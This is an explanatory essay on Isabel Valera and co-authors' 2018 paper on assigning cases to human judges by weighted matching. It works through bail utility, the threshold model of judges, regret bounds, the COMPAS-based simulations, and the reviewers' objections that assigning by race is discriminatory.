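# Isabel Valera on improving the accuracy and fairness of human decision making

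## The question of who decides, and the paper's model of a judge

Courts, police forces and scientific conferences leave yes-or-no decisions about people to individual experts. A judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial, a police officer whether to stop a pedestrian, and an academic whether to accept a paper. Institutions typically assign these cases to experts at random. In *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018), Isabel Valera, Adish Singla and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez asked what an institution could gain by choosing the expert for each case. Under their proposal, the experts still make the decisions, without retraining, but a program assigns the waiting cases based on how each expert tends to decide, so that the decisions as a whole are more accurate and, if the institution wants, more even between groups.

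The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Valera was then at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and her two co-authors were at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. According to her own page, *Isabel Valera*, she received her doctorate in Madrid in 2014 and is now a full professor of machine learning at Saarland University. The work is joint, and Gomez Rodriguez presented it under the same title at a NeurIPS workshop on ethical, social and governance issues in AI.

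Before taking up this question, Valera worked on fair classification, which aims to build prediction programs that do not put a social group at a disadvantage. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers to limit disparate impact, the legal term for outcomes that fall disproportionately on one group. The classifiers did not use anyone's race or sex when making decisions. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) introduced disparate mistreatment, in which a system makes mistakes at different rates for different groups. They recommended this measure of unfairness wherever someone can check whether past decisions were right. In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) relaxed the requirement of equality. Under one of their criteria,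 two groups may fare differently as long as each receives at least as many favourable decisions as it would under strict equality.

In *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018), Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez pointed out that researchers had developed many methods for making algorithms fair, but that methods for human decisions were lacking, although people still make many of the most important decisions. The reviewers, whose reports NeurIPS published, largely accepted this. One knew of no earlier paper that matched decision makers to individuals to improve the decisions. Another noted that crowdsourcing researchers already used matching to assign tasks, so the paper's novelty lies more in how it applies matching than in the matching itself.

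Valera explained more fully what she means by unfairness in talks she gave after the paper, most of them about algorithms. In *(un)Fairness in algorithmic decision-making*, Valera (2021) quoted a definition by which to discriminate is to "wrongfully impose a relative disadvantage on persons" because they belong to a salient social group. Her slides also state that fairness has no universal definition. She suggested equal outcomes where past decisions may be biased, and equal error rates where the truth about each case is available. In *Ethical Machine Learning*, a lecture from the same year, she asked how to align decisions with human goals and values, and added that these differ between people in different roles. Saarland University's page for *Society-Aware Machine Learning*, a project for which she won a European grant, lists these roles as the owners of an algorithm, the consumers it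 affects, and the regulators, all of whom should agree on its design. In *Society-centered AI*, Valera (2025) called for a shift from "owner-centered to society-centered AI". The 2018 paper represents these interests much more simply, with one quantity for the decision maker's gain, another for each group's benefit, and a cap on the difference between groups.

### Bail in numbers

A judge decides whether to detain a defendant awaiting trial (d = 1) or release them (d = 0). The risk p is the probability that the defendant would reoffend if released, given their group z (race, in the paper's example) and the other facts in the file, such as the current charge and missed court dates. Detention also burdens the defendant and the public, and the constant c measures that burden in units of crime prevented. If c = 0.5, the burden of detaining two people equals the benefit of preventing one crime.

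The formula for utility comes from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. Let Y = 1 if the person would reoffend and 0 otherwise. Then

u = E[Yd − cd] = E[d(p − c)],

where E stands for the average over all cases. The second form follows because, among people with the same facts in their files, the average of Y is simply p. Each detention therefore adds p − c to the total, and each release adds nothing. With c = 0.5, detaining someone whose risk is 0.7 gains 0.2, and detaining someone whose risk is 0.4 loses 0.1. This is what "accuracy" means in the paper's title. It differs from the share of correct decisions, since a narrow misjudgment costs less than a gross one.

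The best rule is therefore to detain when p is at least c and release otherwise, regardless of group. Any other rule would detain someone when the expected net benefit of detention is negative, or release someone when it is positive. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that this rule holds everyone to the same standard, which is one respectable meaning of equality.

It doesn't give equal results, however. Valera and her co-authors define a group's benefit as the fraction of its members who get the favourable decision. For bail that is the release rate, b(z) = E[1 − d] within group z. Disparate impact is the gap between the two rates,

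DI = |b(1) − b(0)|,

and the institution picks a number α that the gap should not exceed. (In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar and colleagues had used a ratio instead, after a rule of thumb backed by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission: one group's rate should be at least 80% of the other's.) Corbett-Davies and colleagues computed what a single threshold would do in Broward County, Florida, if it detained 30% of defendants overall. It would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. That is a gap of 22 percentage points in release rates, and it fails the 80% test as well, at about 73%.

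The earlier papers give some reason to doubt that disparate impact is the right measure here. Zafar and colleagues called it potentially "quite misleading" where one can verify decisions, and pretrial risk was among their examples for comparing error rates instead. The 2018 paper focuses on disparate impact for ease of exposition, and says that similar reasoning covers the error-rate notions. Group benefit also counts decisions but does not measure their value to the people concerned. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026), which Valera co-wrote, directly measures the utility of the people subject to the decisions, on the ground that a wrongful rejection may harm someone with few alternatives far more than someone with many.

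If the institution does want a small gap between groups, the best rule is still a threshold rule, but the threshold can now depend on the group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue this for the strictest case, equal detention rates. If a fixed share of each group must go to jail, the least wasteful choice is to detain the riskiest people in each group up to that share. When risk is distributed differently in the two groups, the threshold is a different value of p in each.

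In an invented example, two groups are equally large, with risks spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B, and c = 0.5. The single threshold detains 50% of A and 37.5% of B. Equalising the rates with the least loss of utility means raising A's threshold to about 0.56 and lowering B's to about 0.44, which detains about 44% of each group. Some people in A then go free although detaining them would have been worthwhile, and some in B are jailed although detaining them is not. This lowers utility by only about 2%. If α were 0.125 or more, the single threshold could stay, because the gap between the groups would already be within the limit.

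The tradeoff can be worse in real data. In Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equal detention rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and that the single threshold would have released 17% of the people detained under equal rates.

### A judge as a pair of thresholds

So far the rules describe an ideal decision maker. Valera and her co-authors, taking their cue from work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on bail, give real ones the same form with the wrong numbers in it. Judge v detains a defendant from group z when

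p ≥ θ(v, z).

A judge with a low threshold θ is harsh, and one with a high θ is lenient. A judge who is easier on white defendants than on black ones has a higher threshold for white defendants. Two thresholds, one per group, fully describe each judge.

If c = 0.5 and a judge's threshold θ is 0.3, the judge detains a defendant with p = 0.4, whom the ideal rule would release. This mistake lowers expected utility by 0.1. The same judge correctly detains a defendant with p = 0.7 and correctly releases one with p = 0.2. The judge's severity does harm only when p falls between θ and c, here between 0.3 and 0.5, because for any other p the decision is the same as under the ideal rule.

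Assigning cases to suitable judges takes advantage of this. A lenient colleague with a threshold of 0.8 would err only between 0.5 and 0.8. If the lenient judge gets the defendant with p = 0.4 and the harsh judge gets the one with p = 0.7, both decisions are right, for a total of 0.2. If the cases are swapped, both decisions are wrong, for a total of −0.1. Assigning them at random gives 0.05 on average. Neither judge follows the ideal rule, but together they can reproduce its decisions if each gets the right cases.

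The first reviewer distinguished two ways random assignment loses utility. Some judges use different thresholds for different groups, which holds one group to a higher standard. Judges who treat the groups alike may still be too harsh or too lenient with everyone. Choosing the judge for each case can help with both problems. With many judges and many cases, assigning them becomes a matching problem, and the program may have to learn the judges' thresholds as it assigns cases.

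The model is this simple because it makes several assumptions, the strongest being that all experts see the same true risk p and differ only in how much risk they tolerate. The authors say this openly and leave the harder case to future work. But the assumption fits poorly with their motivation, because they attribute imperfect decisions to limited experience and faulty probabilistic reasoning as well as to bias. The model can represent a judge who always overestimates risk by the same amount, since that judge acts just like one with a lower threshold, but not a judge whose estimates are too high in one case and too low in the next.

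The program also needs p, and the authors suggest that a model trained on past cases could supply an estimate. But one could then apply the threshold c directly, without a judge. The authors don't address this, except to remark that human decisions are still prevalent. The third reviewer said more bluntly that algorithms won't replace human decision makers any time soon. On that view, assignment is a way to use a risk estimate while a person keeps the decision.

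Thresholds also never change. Judges in the model do not learn from their cases, tire, or react to being sent an unusual selection of defendants. Each round has a batch of cases, and an expert takes at most one of them, so the pool needs at least as many experts as the batch has cases. The first reviewer remarked that courts usually have more defendants than judges, so every judge has to work in every round and some cases wait.

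Finally, the model counts only the immediate effects of a decision, not what detention does to a person's later life or to a neighbourhood. It treats all crimes as equally harmful, and likewise all detentions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues made these simplifications first, and thought they could relax them without changing their results much. The model also limits the decision to yes or no. Valera (2024) has since argued, in the context of bank loans, for moving beyond binary decisions, because the terms of a loan can discriminate too.

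The word "bias" remains a difficulty. In the preprint, Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018) headed their account of judges "Biased humans as threshold decision rules". The final version drops "Biased" from the heading but still describes the thresholds as representing a judge's "biases (or preferences)" towards groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that economists who study discrimination similarly equate taste-based discrimination with thresholds that differ by race. Yet the best rule under a disparate impact limit also has thresholds that differ by race. The first reviewer asked in what sense a judge with unequal thresholds is biased.

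In the model, a judge who applies different thresholds to two groups is in error only if this departs from the rule the institution has chosen as its target. If there is no limit on disparate impact, the target is a threshold of c for everybody, and any difference between a judge's two thresholds is an error for the assignment to work around. With a limit, the target may require some difference, and a judge who already had exactly that difference would be ideal. The legal view may differ. *Fairness Constraints* classed the use of race at the moment of decision, even to even out results, as disparate treatment, and Gupta and colleagues still attach "legal and ethical concerns" to group-specific rules. The assignment program uses race with or without the limit, because race determines which of a judge's two thresholds will apply. Without the limit, it uses race to bring everyone closer to one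 standard, but with the limit it may deliberately hold the groups to different standards, which is what the reviewers object to on ethical grounds.

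## Assigning cases by matching, and what the theory guarantees

If the program knows every judge's thresholds, it can predict what each judge would do with each waiting case. Valera and colleagues represent a round as a graph, with the judges on one side, the cases on the other, and a line, called an edge, for every possible pairing. Each edge has a weight equal to the utility of that pairing:

w = p − c if the judge would detain the defendant, and w = 0 otherwise.

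A matching is a set of edges in which no judge or case appears twice. Its total weight is the total utility of the decisions, so the best assignment for the round is the matching with the largest total weight, known as a maximum weighted matching.

Adding a judge with a threshold of 0.5 to the earlier example of a harsh and a lenient judge (again with c = 0.5) gives these weights:

| Judge's threshold | Case A (p = 0.7) | Case B (p = 0.4) |
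|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The judge with a threshold of 0.5 follows the ideal rule and would decide either case correctly, but can take only one of them. The best total is still 0.2, and three of the six possible assignments reach it. The other three total 0.1, 0 and −0.1, so random assignment averages 0.1.

With 60 judges and 20 cases, there are about 10^34 possible assignments, but textbook algorithms can find a maximum weighted matching exactly and quickly without trying them all. The program can solve each round separately because thresholds never change and every judge is free again in the next round.

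Every defendant needs a decision, but a maximum weighted matching may leave a case out. If all the free judges would wrongly detain someone, every edge to that case has a negative weight, and the total is higher without it. Valera and colleagues don't mention this, but adding the same constant to every weight, large enough to make them all positive, fixes the problem. Every full assignment has m edges, so all their totals rise by the same amount and their ranking stays the same, but leaving a case out can no longer raise the total.

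### With a limit on disparate impact

When the institution also limits disparate impact, the program starts from the ideal rule for equal release rates, which has its own threshold for each group. Let m(z) be the number of defendants from group z in the batch, and b*(z) the number of them that this rule would release. The assignment must keep the actual number of releases, b(z), within a band:

b*(z) − α m(z) ≤ b(z) ≤ b*(z) + α m(z).

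For example, let c = 0.5 and α = 0, and take a batch of four defendants. The two in group 0 have risks of 0.7 and 0.3, and the two in group 1 have risks of 0.7 and 0.6. Without a fairness limit, the best decisions detain everyone except the defendant at 0.3, for a utility of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. That frees half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Releasing the defendant at 0.6 as well makes the release rates equal and lowers utility by 0.1, to 0.4. Detaining the defendant at 0.3 instead would also make them equal, but would lower utility by 0.2. The program therefore sends the 0.6 case to a lenient judge, whose threshold for group 1 is above 0.6, and the 0.7 case from the same group to a stricter one.

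Valera and colleagues turn the band into a known problem by rewriting its lower end. Every defendant gets one decision or the other, so requiring a minimum number of releases is the same as setting a maximum number of detentions. Each group then has two caps:

releases ≤ b*(z) + α m(z)

detentions ≤ (1 + α) m(z) − b*(z).

Each edge also gets one of four colours, according to the defendant's group and the decision that judge would make. Finding the heaviest matching that keeps every colour within its cap is called bounded colour matching. In the example, all four caps are 1. *Bi-Criteria and Approximation Algorithms for Restricted Matchings* (Mastrolilli and Stamoulis, 2013) illustrates the general problem with a school games day. Each pair of students wants to play a particular game, the school has a limited number of boards for each game, and the organisers want as many pairs as possible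 to play.

The pool may not contain judges who would make the required decisions. Valera and colleagues therefore assume that there are at least twice as many judges as cases (n ≥ 2m) and that, for each group, at least m(1 − α) judges have thresholds below c and at least m(1 − α) have thresholds at or above c. For 20 cases and α = 0.1, that means at least 40 judges, with at least 18 on each side of c for each group.

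These conditions don't guarantee a solution. Suppose the four defendants above face a pool of eight judges, four with a threshold of 0.4 for everyone and four with a threshold of 0.55. This pool meets all the conditions, but every judge in it would release the defendant at 0.3 and detain the other three, so no assignment can bring the groups' rates closer together. Equal rates require a judge with a threshold above 0.6, so one just above c is not enough. For rounds without a suitable assignment, Valera and her coauthors suggest adding experts to the pool, taking fewer cases per round, or assigning that round at random.

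The band also allows the groups' release rates to differ by more than α. If each group has ten defendants in the batch, the target is five releases in each and α = 0.1, one group may have six releases and the other four, so their release rates are 60% and 40%. By Valera and colleagues' earlier definition, the difference between the two groups' rates, disparate impact is 0.2. Within a round, however, they measure the gap by subtracting one group's number of releases from the other's and dividing by the size of the whole batch, which gives (6 − 4)/20 = 0.1.

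### What the one-half guarantee covers

Bounded colour matching is much harder than ordinary matching. Mastrolilli and Stamoulis note that it is NP-complete even on two-sided graphs like this one, so nobody knows a fast algorithm that solves every instance. They offer approximation algorithms, which they call "bi-criteria" because they measure both how close a solution's total comes to the best possible one and how far it exceeds the caps. Their algorithm for weighted edges guarantees at least half of the best total, with at most one edge too many in any colour. Valera and colleagues rely on this guarantee, citing an earlier version of the work.

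The algorithm first allows fractional assignments, as if a judge could take half a case. This makes the problem a linear program, which computers solve easily. The algorithm then drops the constraints one at a time, re-solving as it goes. It drops a colour's cap only when the number of edges left in that colour exceeds the cap by at most one, which keeps the final overshoot small. Once all the constraints are gone, the remaining edges form separate paths and loops. Taking alternate edges splits each path or loop into two matchings, and the algorithm keeps the heavier one, which has at least half the weight.

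The guarantee requires that no weight is negative, but the weight p − c is negative whenever a judge would detain someone whose risk is below c. The guarantee also lets the algorithm leave cases unmatched, while the rewriting of the band works only if every case gets a decision. In the four-defendant example, the algorithm could leave out the 0.6 case, detain one person in each group and release one in group 0. This respects all four caps and reaches the best possible total, 0.4, but releases nobody in group 1. If the court then gave the leftover case to a judge with a threshold of 0.5, both members of group 1 would be detained.

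Adding a constant to the weights no longer solves the problem, because the guarantee would then be only half of the best inflated total. With 0.5 added to each weight, the best total in the example rises from 0.4 to 2.4, and half of that is 1.2. Even the worst possible set of decisions, which detains only the defendant at 0.3, has an inflated total of 1.8, which already exceeds that guarantee.

The permitted overshoot also matters in small batches. In the example, allowing one extra detention in group 1 is enough to restore the unconstrained decisions. With ten defendants in each group, an extra release in one group and an extra detention in the other create a gap of 20 percentage points in release rates.

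The algorithm may still do well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A better guarantee may also have been possible. Mastrolilli and Stamoulis mention earlier methods that get arbitrarily close to the best total when the number of caps is fixed, and here there are only four.

### Learning the thresholds from decisions

In practice, the program has to infer the thresholds from the judges' decisions. A judge who detains a defendant with risk p must have a threshold of p or less for that group, and a judge who releases the defendant must have a higher one. For each judge and group, the program therefore keeps an interval that runs from the highest risk among defendants the judge has released to the lowest risk among those the judge has detained. For a new judge, the interval starts at 0–1. If the judge detains someone at 0.7, releases someone at 0.4 and then detains someone at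 0.5, it shrinks to 0–0.7, then to 0.4–0.7, and finally to 0.4–0.5. If the third defendant's risk had been 0.9, the interval would have stayed at 0.4–0.7, because the program could already predict that decision.

This way of learning doesn't depend on whether anyone reoffends, but it requires judges to be perfectly consistent. If a judge releases one defendant at 0.8 and later detains another from the same group at 0.6, no threshold fits both decisions. The interval's lower end is above its upper end, and the formulas no longer work.

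The program also has to estimate which thresholds within the interval are more likely. Valera and colleagues start from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and squeeze the whole curve into the interval as it narrows. Under the laws of probability, they should instead cut off the parts of the curve outside the interval and keep the shape of the rest. The two methods agree if the starting curve is flat. But if it peaks at 0.5 and the interval has narrowed to 0.6–0.9, the correct curve is highest at 0.6, while the squeezed one peaks at 0.75.

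The obvious next step is to take a single best guess for each threshold and match as before. Valera and colleagues prove, in their Proposition 1, that this can go wrong forever. Their proof uses two judges and one case per round. Detention costs nothing (c = 0), so the best policy is to detain everyone. With a guess of 0.5 for the untested judge, the example works like this:

- Risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.
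- The program knows that judge 1 has a threshold of 0.25. It guesses 0.5 for judge 2, whose true threshold is 0.
- It therefore expects judge 2 to release everybody and always chooses judge 1, who also wins ties. Judge 1 detains only the riskier half of the defendants, for an average utility of 0.1875 a round.
- Judge 2 would have detained them all, for an average of 0.25.

Judge 2 never gets a case, so the guess never changes and the program keeps losing 0.0625 a round. In a companion example with a guess of 0, the paper gives the loss as an eighth of the guess, which would be zero. The correct figure is an eighth per round, so the result still holds.

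The proposition shows that best guesses can fail, not that they usually do. If every judge in a court had to work in every round, none would stay untested, but a judge might still get only cases that reveal nothing new.

Posterior sampling avoids the trap by drawing thresholds at random from the program's current probability distributions. In each round, the program draws a threshold for every judge and group, finds the best matching as if the draws were true, and updates the intervals once the judges have decided. Suppose the distribution for judge 2's threshold starts out uniform between 0 and 1. The program then tries judge 2 whenever a defendant's risk is below 0.25, so that judge 1 would release, and the threshold drawn for judge 2 is no higher than that risk. This happens in one round in 16 on average. If judge 2 then detains a defendant at 0.15, judge 2's threshold must be at most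 0.15. From then on, the program sends judge 2 every case between 0.15 and 0.25, and some of the lower ones as well.

### How much the √T bound says

Theorem 2 of Valera and colleagues concerns regret, the utility lost by not knowing the thresholds from the start. With posterior sampling, they prove, expected regret grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of rounds. Under such a bound, quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles the limit on the total loss, so the limit on the average loss per round halves. (Their formula for regret averages over rounds, but the theorems make sense only for totals.)

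They take the result from *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013), which studies programs that learn by trial and error in an unfamiliar environment. The proof relies on the fact that, given everything observed so far, the true environment and the randomly drawn one have the same probability distribution. On average, then, the best plan for the drawn environment would achieve exactly as much there as the best plan for the true environment would achieve in the true one. The expected loss is therefore the average difference between what the program's chosen plan would achieve in the drawn environment and what it achieves in the true one, and this difference shrinks as the program gathers data. The proof requires draws from the correct distribution, so squeezing the Beta curve into the interval invalidates it unless the curve is flat.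 The proof also bounds only the average loss over all the pools of judges that the starting beliefs allow, so the loss for a particular pool could exceed the bound.

To apply the theorem, Valera and colleagues treat each possible assignment of a whole batch as one action and each possible batch as one state of the environment. Written out, their bound is of the order of

S √(K T log(SKT)),

where S is the number of possible batches and K = n!/(n − m)! is the number of possible assignments. For 60 judges and 20 cases, K is about 10^34.

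The bound is informative only if it is smaller than the largest possible total loss. If the loss is at most 1 per round, the total over T rounds can't exceed T, so the bound adds nothing until T is greater than S²K. Even if the same batch came back every time (S = 1), this would take more than 10^34 rounds. If each of the 20 defendants could be any of ten types, S would be 10^20 and it would take more than 10^74 rounds. The longest simulation in the paper has 1,000 rounds. The paper acknowledges that S is finite only if the defendants' features take discrete values, so the theorem doesn't cover risks that vary continuously.

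The enormous constant probably comes from the method of proof, not from posterior sampling itself. The proof treats the 10^34 assignments as unrelated, but the program has only 120 thresholds to learn, two for each judge, and each decision gives information about every assignment that involves the same judge. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, studied a similar problem, in which a program chooses a set of items and sees the result for each one. The number of possible sets is also very large, but they proved that regret grows only polynomially with the number of items and the size of the set.

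*An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) restates their general bound as √(Γ H T). Γ relates the loss in a round to the information gained, and H is the entropy of the best action, which measures the initial uncertainty about which action that is. With K possible actions, H is at most the natural logarithm of K, which is about 78 for the 60 judges. The bound doesn't carry over directly, because the best assignment changes with every batch, but it suggests that a far better bound may exist.

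However, an average over many problems can hide very bad ones. *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions* (Zhang and Combes, 2021) proved that posterior sampling's regret can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In its main example, the program chooses between two routes with m links each. It has tried only the worse route, whose links are nearly perfect, so it has little information about the other. Its random draws for the untried links average about a half. The chance that m such draws add up to more than the familiar route's score shrinks exponentially as m grows, so the program may take an extremely long time to try the better route.

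Zhang and Combes also included a simple matching problem among the structures they considered. In *Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits* (2024), they removed the exponential growth by spreading out the random draws slightly more, especially early on. The trap seems less likely with judges, because the program can swap them one at a time and each decision reveals something definite about a threshold, but Theorem 2 doesn't rule it out for a particular court.

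Theorem 3 extends the √T bound to decisions with a fairness limit, but only for a modified problem, in which Valera and colleagues replace the band with Lagrange multipliers that make releases in a group more or less attractive. They call the two problems equivalent. (Their formula adds the penalty for leaving the band where it should subtract it, presumably by mistake.) In the four-defendant example, a bonus of 0.15 for each release in group 1 achieves the desired result, because releasing the defendant at 0.6 is now worth 0.15, more than the 0.1 from detention, while the defendant at 0.7 is still worth detaining.

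But suppose both members of group 1 had a risk of 0.6. With enough lenient judges available, neither would go free if the bonus were below 0.1, and both would if it were above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, freeing neither, one or both would score equally, so no bonus ensures that exactly one goes free. The first reviewer made the related point that if many defendants share the same risk, the best rule has to be partly random. Such ties are likely when features take only a few values, which is the case the theorem covers.

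Bonuses for releases have a practical advantage because they change only the edge weights, so once they are set, ordinary matching finds the best assignment exactly. The experiments with a fairness limit use the approximate colour-matching algorithm instead. Theorem 3 doesn't apply to that algorithm, because the proof requires the best matching for the drawn thresholds in every round. An algorithm that guarantees only half of the best total could fall short by the other half in every round, and the total loss would then grow in proportion to T, however accurately the program had estimated the judges' thresholds.

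## Simulations with invented judges, and the objection to assigning by race

Valera and colleagues tested their method in two computer simulations. For one, they invented both the cases and the experts. For the other, they used the records of real defendants in Florida but still invented the judges. Both simulations compare four ways of reaching decisions:

- Random gives each case to a randomly chosen expert.
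- Known matches cases to experts whose thresholds the program knows from the start.
- Unknown also matches them, but the program has to learn the thresholds by posterior sampling.
- Optimal uses no experts and applies the best rule directly, with or without a limit on disparate impact.

The first reviewer thought the comparison between Random and Unknown mattered most in practice, because a court would not know its judges' thresholds at the start.

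### Invented cases

The first simulation has 60 experts, 20 cases a round and 1,000 rounds, with c = 0.5. Each person is equally likely to belong to either group. Risks follow a Beta(3, 5) distribution in group 0, with an average of 0.375, and a Beta(4, 3) distribution in group 1, with an average of 0.57. The experts' thresholds for group 1 are concentrated around 0.5 (Beta(5, 5)), but those for group 0 are concentrated near 0 and 1 (Beta(0.5, 0.5)), so about half of the experts say yes to either nearly everyone or almost no one in group 0. Unlike in the bail example, "yes" is the favourable decision.

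According to the paper, matching gave higher utility and lower disparate impact than random assignment, even when the program had to learn the thresholds, and Known came close to Optimal. The results appear only as bar charts without printed values. However, the distributions are simple enough to calculate what Random and Optimal should achieve on average when there is no fairness limit:

| | Random | Optimal |
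|---|---|---|
| Utility per decision | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| Share of group 0 that gets a yes | 41% | 23% |
| Share of group 1 that gets a yes | 62% | 66% |
| Gap between the groups | 21 points | 43 points |

Optimal roughly doubles the utility, which is consistent with the chart, whose axis ends at 0.08. About three-quarters of the gain comes from group 0, where the randomly assigned experts do worse than they would by turning everyone down. The size of the gain therefore depends largely on the extreme thresholds that Valera and colleagues chose for that group.

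Optimal also doubles the gap between the groups. Known and Unknown imitate Optimal, so without a limit they should widen the gap too. The claim that matching lowers disparate impact can therefore only be true for runs with a tight enough limit.

The first reviewer asked how the experiments define disparate impact, and the final paper gives no explicit definition. The chart's axis ends at 0.25, which is too low to show a gap of 0.43 but high enough to show half of it. That suggests the bars show the paper's measure for a single round, which here is about half the gap in rates.

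The size of the pool almost guarantees that Known comes close to Optimal. For each group, about 30 of the 60 experts have thresholds below 0.5 and the rest have thresholds above it. If someone's risk is above 0.5, every expert with a threshold below 0.5 decides as Optimal would, and if the risk is below 0.5, every expert with a threshold above 0.5 does. With only 20 cases to assign, the program almost never runs out of suitable experts.

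Two reviewers objected to this surplus of judges, since real courts have no spare ones. Matching can still help in such a court, as it did in the earlier example with one harsh and one lenient judge, but the simulations don't show how much of the gain would remain.

The regret chart covers the first 500 rounds and shows the average loss per decision. This average should fall like 1/√T, though the paper says that regret decreases at a rate of √T, which grows. The chart's axis is marked from 0.01 to 0.05. The full advantage of Optimal over Random is 0.036 per decision, so an average loss of 0.05 would be worse than assigning cases at random. A loss of 0.01 would leave about 70% of the gain.

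### Real defendants

The second simulation uses a file that the news organisation ProPublica compiled in 2016. It covers people in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities screened in 2013 and 2014 with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The file lists each person's age, sex, race and criminal record, and whether they reoffended within two years. Valera and colleagues used a quarter of the data to estimate risk by logistic regression and split the rest at random into 197 rounds of 20 people. These numbers are consistent with *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), which reports that 5,278 black and white defendants remain after ProPublica's own filters.

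The simulation doesn't test real judges' decisions, although the paper's introduction refers to "real jail-or-release decisions by judges". The data don't identify the judges, so Valera and colleagues made up 60 thresholds centred on 0.5. They acknowledge this and say that data with judges' identities would be very valuable. In the main results, each invented judge uses the same threshold for both races.

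Matching again beat random assignment on utility and disparate impact, whether or not the program knew the thresholds. It also did better on what the paper calls true utility, which replaces each estimated risk with what the person later did. This shows that the risk estimates contain some information, but not much. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, a logistic regression using seven facts about each defendant was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 53% for predicting that nobody would reoffend.

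The invented judges also base their decisions on these estimates. A real judge might notice something in court that the file leaves out, or might misread the file, but the simulation doesn't account for either possibility.

The preprint and the authors' own copy reverse the decisions in their description of this experiment, using d = 1 for release. Under the utility formula, that would reward a court for releasing the people most likely to reoffend. The proceedings version uses d = 1 for detention, the only coding that fits the reported results. According to the paper, the program narrowed the gap by releasing fewer white defendants. If d = 1 meant release, white defendants, whose estimated risks are lower on average, would already have had the lower release rate, and reducing it would have widened the gap.

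The third reviewer asked how Known could have higher utility than Optimal in several experiments, when its judges use worse thresholds. The final paper explains that the approximate matching algorithm sometimes gains utility by breaking the fairness limit. In those cases Known's higher utility isn't a better result, because Known is solving an easier problem. The band allowed around the target number of releases may also contribute. Optimal meets the target exactly, but Known can release any number within the band, so it can sometimes have higher utility without breaking the limit. Neither explanation applies when there is no limit, because then no assignment can have higher expected utility than Optimal.

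### Problems in the Florida file

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the two-year file. ProPublica left out people it had observed for less than two years, but only if they had not reoffended. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the file and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. If the extra reoffenders resembled the others, a person with an estimated risk of 0.5 should have had an estimate of about 0.41, and a court with c = 0.5 should have released them. The mistake barely changed COMPAS's error rates, so matching might still beat random assignment with corrected data, but the utilities and release rates would differ.

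The outcome also fits bail poorly, because two years is usually much longer than the wait for a trial. The file also records arrests, not crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that rearrest data exaggerate racial differences in risk, so a fairness limit that appears to sacrifice accuracy may be correcting an error. If they are right, a single threshold of c detains too many black defendants, and the simulation overstates the loss caused by the limit. The true utility measure can't reveal this because it relies on the same arrests.

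*It's COMPASlicated* concludes that such datasets are poorly suited to comparing fairness methods and support only limited claims about the real world. The Florida experiment is best read as a second synthetic test with a more realistic spread of risks, and it provides little evidence about what would happen in a Broward County courtroom.

### Pools with biased judges

Valera and colleagues also measured how often a round has any assignment that meets the fairness limit. They varied how much the judges' thresholds differ, and compared a pool in which every judge treats the races alike with one in which half of the judges are biased. They report that varied pools meet the limit more often, and that the program can still ensure fairness when half of the judges are biased. (The chart's caption describes the probability that a round is not feasible, but its axis, which runs from 0.5 to 1, gives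 the probability that it is.)

The chart understates how varied most of the pools are. Valera and colleagues draw thresholds from a Beta(τ, τ) distribution and give its standard deviation as 1/(4τ(2τ + 1)), but the correct formula is 1/(2√(2τ + 1)). The chart's labels match the square root of the printed formula, which equals the true standard deviation only when τ = 1. The pool labelled 0.03 therefore has a true standard deviation of about 0.1, and the experiment did not test judges who are more alike than that.

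Each biased judge's threshold for detaining black defendants is 1.2 times the threshold for white defendants. For example, a judge who detains white defendants at a risk of 0.5 or higher detains black defendants only at 0.6 or higher. By the paper's definitions, these judges are more lenient towards black defendants. Black defendants have higher estimated risks in this dataset, so this bias should, if anything, make equal release rates easier to reach. Judges who were harsher on black defendants would have been a more demanding test.

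The third reviewer was unimpressed because the program can avoid the biased judges altogether once it has identified them. With three judges per case, half of them unbiased, it has 30 unbiased judges for 20 cases. The first reviewer wanted to see other degrees of bias and other shares of biased judges, but the final paper has only this comparison. It also reports no utility or disparate impact for the biased pool, so the feasibility chart is the only evidence for the claim about fairness.

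### Harsh judges for one race

The third reviewer objected mainly on ethical grounds. The reviewer presumed that meeting the limit means sending harsh judges to defendants of one race and lenient judges to defendants of the other, which is "pretty clearly discriminatory". The paper's finding that varied pools help would then just mean that a court needs some very strict judges for one group and some very lenient ones for the other. The first reviewer also expected people to see the assignments as discriminatory and asked for more discussion.

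The program doesn't need to separate the judges that completely, because only the cases near the line matter. A white defendant with a risk of 0.1 can go to almost any judge, since nearly all would release them. To release fewer white defendants, the program sends some with risks just below c to judges it expects to detain them. But this still means detaining people because of their race, when they should go free under the court's own weighing of harms. In the main Florida results, every judge held black and white defendants to the same standard, so the double standard came only from the assignments.

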